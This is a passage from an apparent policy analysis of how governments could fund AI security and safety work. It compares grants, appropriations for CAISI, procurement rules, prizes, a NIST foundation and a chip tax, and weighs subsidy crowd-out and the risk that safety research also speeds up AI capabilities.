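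By then the fund had grown to £27 million, only part of it public money. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, and the other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences, and government bodies in Canada and Australia. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000. At that average, the original £15 million would have paid for only 33 projects, so the fund quickly put the extra money to use.

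AISI turned down 41 shortlisted proposals, which would have cost about £18 million ($25 million) at the average grant size. Some presumably failed the final expert review, so £18 million probably overstates the cost of the good work that went unfunded. The 700 or so earlier rejections are weaker evidence of need, because applying takes little effort and researchers can describe their existing work as alignment to apply to a new fund.

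The UK AI Security Institute drew a similar response with a smaller program for protecting infrastructure and other social systems. Its *Strengthening AI resilience* reports more than 300 applications for 20 grants of up to £200,000 each.

These numbers show that researchers want the money, but they don't yet show that it buys protection. AISI appears to have published no assessment of what the 60 projects have achieved. It had planned to open another round in the summer after the awards, but AISI's *The Alignment Project* now lists applications as closed and a similar program in 2026 as "unlikely". A researcher who hires people on a short grant needs to know whether another grant will be available.

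### Seven ways to spend or raise the money

The costs in this table are not comparable totals. Some are published prices and others are illustrations.

| Channel | How it works | Example | Cost or revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct appropriation | An agency hires staff and buys computing | IFP's "equipped" CAISI | $84 million a year |
| Research grants | Outside researchers propose projects | NSF fellowship with fast grants | $40 million a year |
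| Security help for companies | Officials look for weaknesses and share intelligence | Team of 30 specialists | About $10.5 million a year for staff (illustration) |
| Purchasing rules | Sellers must meet a standard to win contracts | Rule that raises prices by 2% on $1 billion of purchases | $20 million a year (illustration) |
| Prizes and purchase commitments | The government pays for results | Senate bill on AI reliability | $10 million over five years |
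| NIST foundation | Donors support the agency's work | CDC Foundation, a similar body for public health | $2.2 billion raised since 1995 |
| Tax on AI chips | Chip buyers pay into public funds | 1% tax on $34 billion of equipment | $340 million raised (illustration) |

Of these options, only a direct appropriation reliably builds lasting expertise inside government, but Congress has to decide on it every year. CAISI has received $10 million for three years in a row, according to FedScoop. The Commerce Department could cover part of the gap from its Non-Recurring Expenses Fund, which typically provides tens of millions of dollars a year for one-time investments. Other agencies could also pay CAISI to run tests for them. The Institute for Progress considers such stopgaps too piecemeal to support even the limited version.

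Grants reach people whom the government could never hire, and they can be awarded quickly. *Grants*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), sets out a schedule of eight to ten weeks from first application to decision, while one American funder takes five months or more to get from a call for proposals to payment. However, AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, after a project meets its milestones, so a small non-profit has to cover the first salaries itself.

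Government security help is most valuable when it gives a company information it can't buy, such as which of its employees a foreign spy agency has approached. Americans for Responsible Innovation endorses the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, which would give the NSA a role in protecting AI laboratories. Cybersecurity Dive reports that a draft House bill would have the Government Accountability Office audit the security of model weights. Audits of this kind cost little compared with the repairs they may lead to.

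Purchasing rules work because companies want to sell to the government. If a company earns $50 million a year from federal contracts and compliance costs $30 million, it will comply, and its other customers may get the safer product too. If it earns $20 million, it will give up the contracts, and the rule will protect government users without changing the product everyone else buys. MacKenzie's *Representatives Lieu, Obernolte Introduce AI Bill* lists procurement among the subjects of the American Leadership in AI Act, but there seems to be no estimate of what such rules would cost.

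Taxpayers pay for a prize only if somebody wins it. The U.S. Senate's *Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025* (2025) would have the Department of Homeland Security hold contests in interpretability and robustness, starting within 270 days of becoming law. Another bill would create NSF prizes of at least $1 million each, according to the Office of Senator Cory Booker's *Bipartisan AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (2026).

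Prize contestants have to pay for their own work, though. If 20 equally good teams each spend $200,000 pursuing a $1 million prize, taxpayers get $4 million of research for $1 million, but each team would win only $50,000 on average. The contest will mostly attract people who had another reason to do the research, or companies with computing power to spare. A contest also needs a clear test of success, which interpretability lacks.

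An advance purchase commitment suits a product that engineers can specify. Kraprayoon suggests the approach for secure computing clusters that can train large models. Suppose the government promises to buy $100 million of equipment if it passes a set of tests. A supplier must spend $40 million on development, with a 50 percent chance of success, and another $30 million on manufacturing if it succeeds. Its expected loss is $5 million, so it declines. Raising the promise to $120 million gives it an expected profit of $5 million. The government pays nothing if the design fails, but it has to keep the money available for years.

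A foundation attached to NIST could use private money to pay for fellowships or rapid tests, with fewer hiring restrictions. The Federation of American Scientists' *A NIST Foundation to Support the Agency’s AI Mandate* offers the CDC Foundation as a model. The CDC Foundation has raised $2.2 billion, an average of about $75 million a year, though donors may be less generous to a standards agency than to public health. The main danger is that donors would gain influence. Critics of existing foundations point to Coca-Cola's donations to the CDC Foundation for research on obesity and diet, and an AI company might pay for the fellows who test its models. The Federation wants donors to disclose their interests and have no say in managing projects. According to FedScoop, a bill to create the foundation failed in the last Congress despite support from four former NIST directors, and its sponsors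 have reintroduced it.

Jones's suggested tax on AI chips would raise money from the industry that creates the risk. The table uses the $34 billion of chips and network equipment from the earlier one-gigawatt example. A 1 percent tax on that equipment would raise $340 million from a single site, four times the cost of the equipped CAISI. But the tax would fall on a hospital's chips as well as a frontier developer's, and some buyers would build abroad to avoid it. Congress would also have to direct the revenue to protection, or it would fund general spending instead.

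### The priced proposals

| Proposal | Published price | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Kraprayoon: fellowship and fast grants | $40 million a year | $40 million |
| Robusto: extra money for NIST's AI work in fiscal 2025 | $47.7 million | $47.7 million |
| U.S. Senate: research prizes | $10 million over five years | $2 million |
| Carchidi: research on safety-critical AI | $1.5 billion over five years | $300 million |
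| Carchidi: a new research institute | $80 million to $100 million over five years | $16 million to $20 million |

In a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, Kraprayoon proposes funding doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, and recruiting other researchers for fixed terms to award small, fast grants. NSF could start with a pilot of $5 million to $10 million under its existing powers. An earlier NSF program of small exploratory grants produced "transformative" results in more than 10 percent of its projects. Kraprayoon also says agencies could move 5 to 10 percent of their existing AI research money to security and reliability. That would be $165 million to $330 million of the $3.3 billion in non-defense spending in fiscal 2025, all taken from other AI research.

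ARI has asked for money several times but has put a dollar figure on only part of what it wants. More than 90 groups, including OpenAI, supported Robusto's request for NIST, which ARI published in January 2025. In an April 2026 letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organizations asked House appropriators to raise NIST's AI funding, without naming a sum. ARI also backs the Senate prize bill as a first step, but at $2 million a year, the bill would pay for very little of the research that ARI says the market neglects.

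The largest request comes from the New Lines Institute, a foreign policy think tank. In *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, Carchidi (2026) argues that no one can guarantee the performance of today's AI models well enough for uses in which a failure could injure people. He wants the government to invest in neuro-symbolic AI, which combines models that learn from examples with older methods based on explicit rules and logic. He hopes engineers could check such a system in a way more like how they check an aircraft.

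That $300 million a year would pay for about 500 grants of the Alignment Project's average size, all on one family of methods. Finding enough good researchers would take years. The money would also buy protection only if developers adopted the results, which is uncertain because their most capable products rely mainly on the approach Carchidi wants to change. A smaller first stage would test both the supply of researchers and developers' willingness to adopt the results before most of the money was committed.

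### Should taxpayers pay for companies' security?

Leading AI companies have tens of billions of dollars to spend and can afford guards, so public money for their data centers could largely replace money they would have spent anyway.

The company from the earlier discussion of incentives shows how this happens. Left alone, it spends $43 million on security, although the best budget for everyone is $121 million. The same formula gives these results for different kinds of help:

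| Policy | Total security spending | Company pays | Government pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | $43 million | $43 million | $0 |
| Fixed grant of $30 million | $43 million | $13 million | $30 million |
| Government pays half of every bill | $69 million | $35 million | $35 million |
| Government pays 80% of every bill | $121 million | $24 million | $97 million |
| Enforced security rule | $121 million | $121 million | Cost of inspections |

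The fixed grant buys no extra protection because the company cuts its own spending by the same amount. Sharing the bills does increase protection, because the company pays only part of each dollar spent on security. But taxpayers spend $97 million to get $78 million more protection, and the company saves the other $19 million. A rule achieves the same level of security at the company's expense if inspectors can enforce it.

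ARI argues that public research money needn't crowd out private money, and cites the National Institutes of Health, whose funding increased biotechnology patents without displacing private investment. The example is relevant to research that companies would not have funded themselves, but it is weak evidence about grants for fences and guards, which companies already buy.

Rules can require companies to use known protective measures, but they don't fund research into new ones. A regulator can't require a reliable test for hidden backdoors until someone has built that test. Companies might develop one to comply with a rule, but they would have little reason to share it with competitors.

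Officials also need enough knowledge to write a sensible rule and recognize when a company is evading it. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) calls for a permanent agency with well-paid, nonpartisan experts. It points to NIST's facial recognition tests, which have ranked products by accuracy since 2017 so that buyers can compare them. Companies submit their products voluntarily, so public expertise can be useful even without regulation.

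Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) combines the two approaches. It proposes minimum federal safety standards, independent government verification that companies meet them, and emergency powers for threats the standards don't yet cover. Such a system would need both legislation and a budget for staff.

Experts have been doubtful about the legislation. In the RAND study by Romanosky and colleagues, 24 specialists rated mandatory audits and safety standards among the least promising measures, and preferred voluntary standards and incentives to find and disclose risks. They also thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely within five to ten years. But they gave these opinions in January and February 2025, well before the Hugging Face break-in, which may have made legislation more politically feasible.

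The case for public money is strongest for things that companies won't or can't buy: research that everyone can use, government testers, intelligence about foreign spies, and better defenses for hospitals. Companies should generally pay to guard and monitor their own systems. SL5 falls between these categories. The government could pay to develop and test the first designs, which any builder could then use, and companies could pay for their own copies.

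Even shared research can benefit companies more than the public. Under Kraprayoon's consortium, companies would keep full commercial rights to the results, while the government could use them for its own purposes. That may be a fair exchange for access to the companies' models, but a funder should at least insist that results be published if they would help other developers prevent harm.

### Research that also makes AI more capable

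Some safety research could increase the danger it is meant to reduce. One Alignment Project grant went to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who are studying a training method whose results should be easier to predict. More predictable results could help developers steer a model away from harmful behavior. The researchers will also test whether a technical change makes training faster and improves performance. If the change cut the computing needed by 10 percent, a developer could train a larger model with the savings.

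The usual reply to this objection is that companies already spend billions of dollars on making AI more capable, so a few grants will hardly change the pace. This is persuasive for routine improvements that a company would soon have found anyway, but less so for an original idea, because one cheap discovery can spread to every developer. The objection also deserves to be taken seriously because, in Gan's model, uncertainty about how much protection research speeds up capabilities can noticeably raise the risk of catastrophe.

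By choosing projects carefully, funders can reduce the risk that spending on protection also makes AI models more powerful. Guarding model weights, screening DNA orders and backing up hospital records carry little of this risk. New training methods carry more, so reviewers should ask how a developer who cared only about performance would use the result. Tests fall in between, because officials can use a good measure of hacking skill to identify a dangerous model, but developers can also use it as a score to improve.

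### What could start now

The table gives rough estimates of how soon new money could begin to buy protection. Where this depends on a new law, the time is counted from the date the law passes.

| Measure | Time needed | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Backups and other basic defenses for hospitals and utilities | Months | Technicians' time |
| Computing for independent researchers | Months | Access to models |
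| Grants for proposals that have already passed a first review | Two to three months | Whether the teams are still available |
| CAISI at $26 million a year | About one year | Hiring |
| Research prizes | Nine months to launch, longer for results | A law and a clear test of success |
| NIST foundation | Two to three years | A law, a board and donors |
| CAISI at $84 million a year | About three years | Hiring |
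| Neuro-symbolic research at $300 million a year | Several years | Trained researchers |
| SL5 chips and data centers | Several years | Design, manufacturing and construction |

The foundation estimate comes from two earlier cases. Congress authorized the CDC Foundation in 1992, and the foundation's fundraising total starts in 1995. In 2022, Congress authorized a similar foundation for the Energy Department, which got its first board in May 2024.

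The slow measures should start first, with small sums. Spending a few million dollars to design a shielded building or specify a secure chip could save a year later on, even if the government hasn't decided whether to build either one. The later stages need funding that agencies can spend over several years. If Congress gave CAISI the full $84 million for one year only, it would have to rush its contracts or let much of the money lapse, and critics could cite the unspent balance as proof that CAISI never needed the money.
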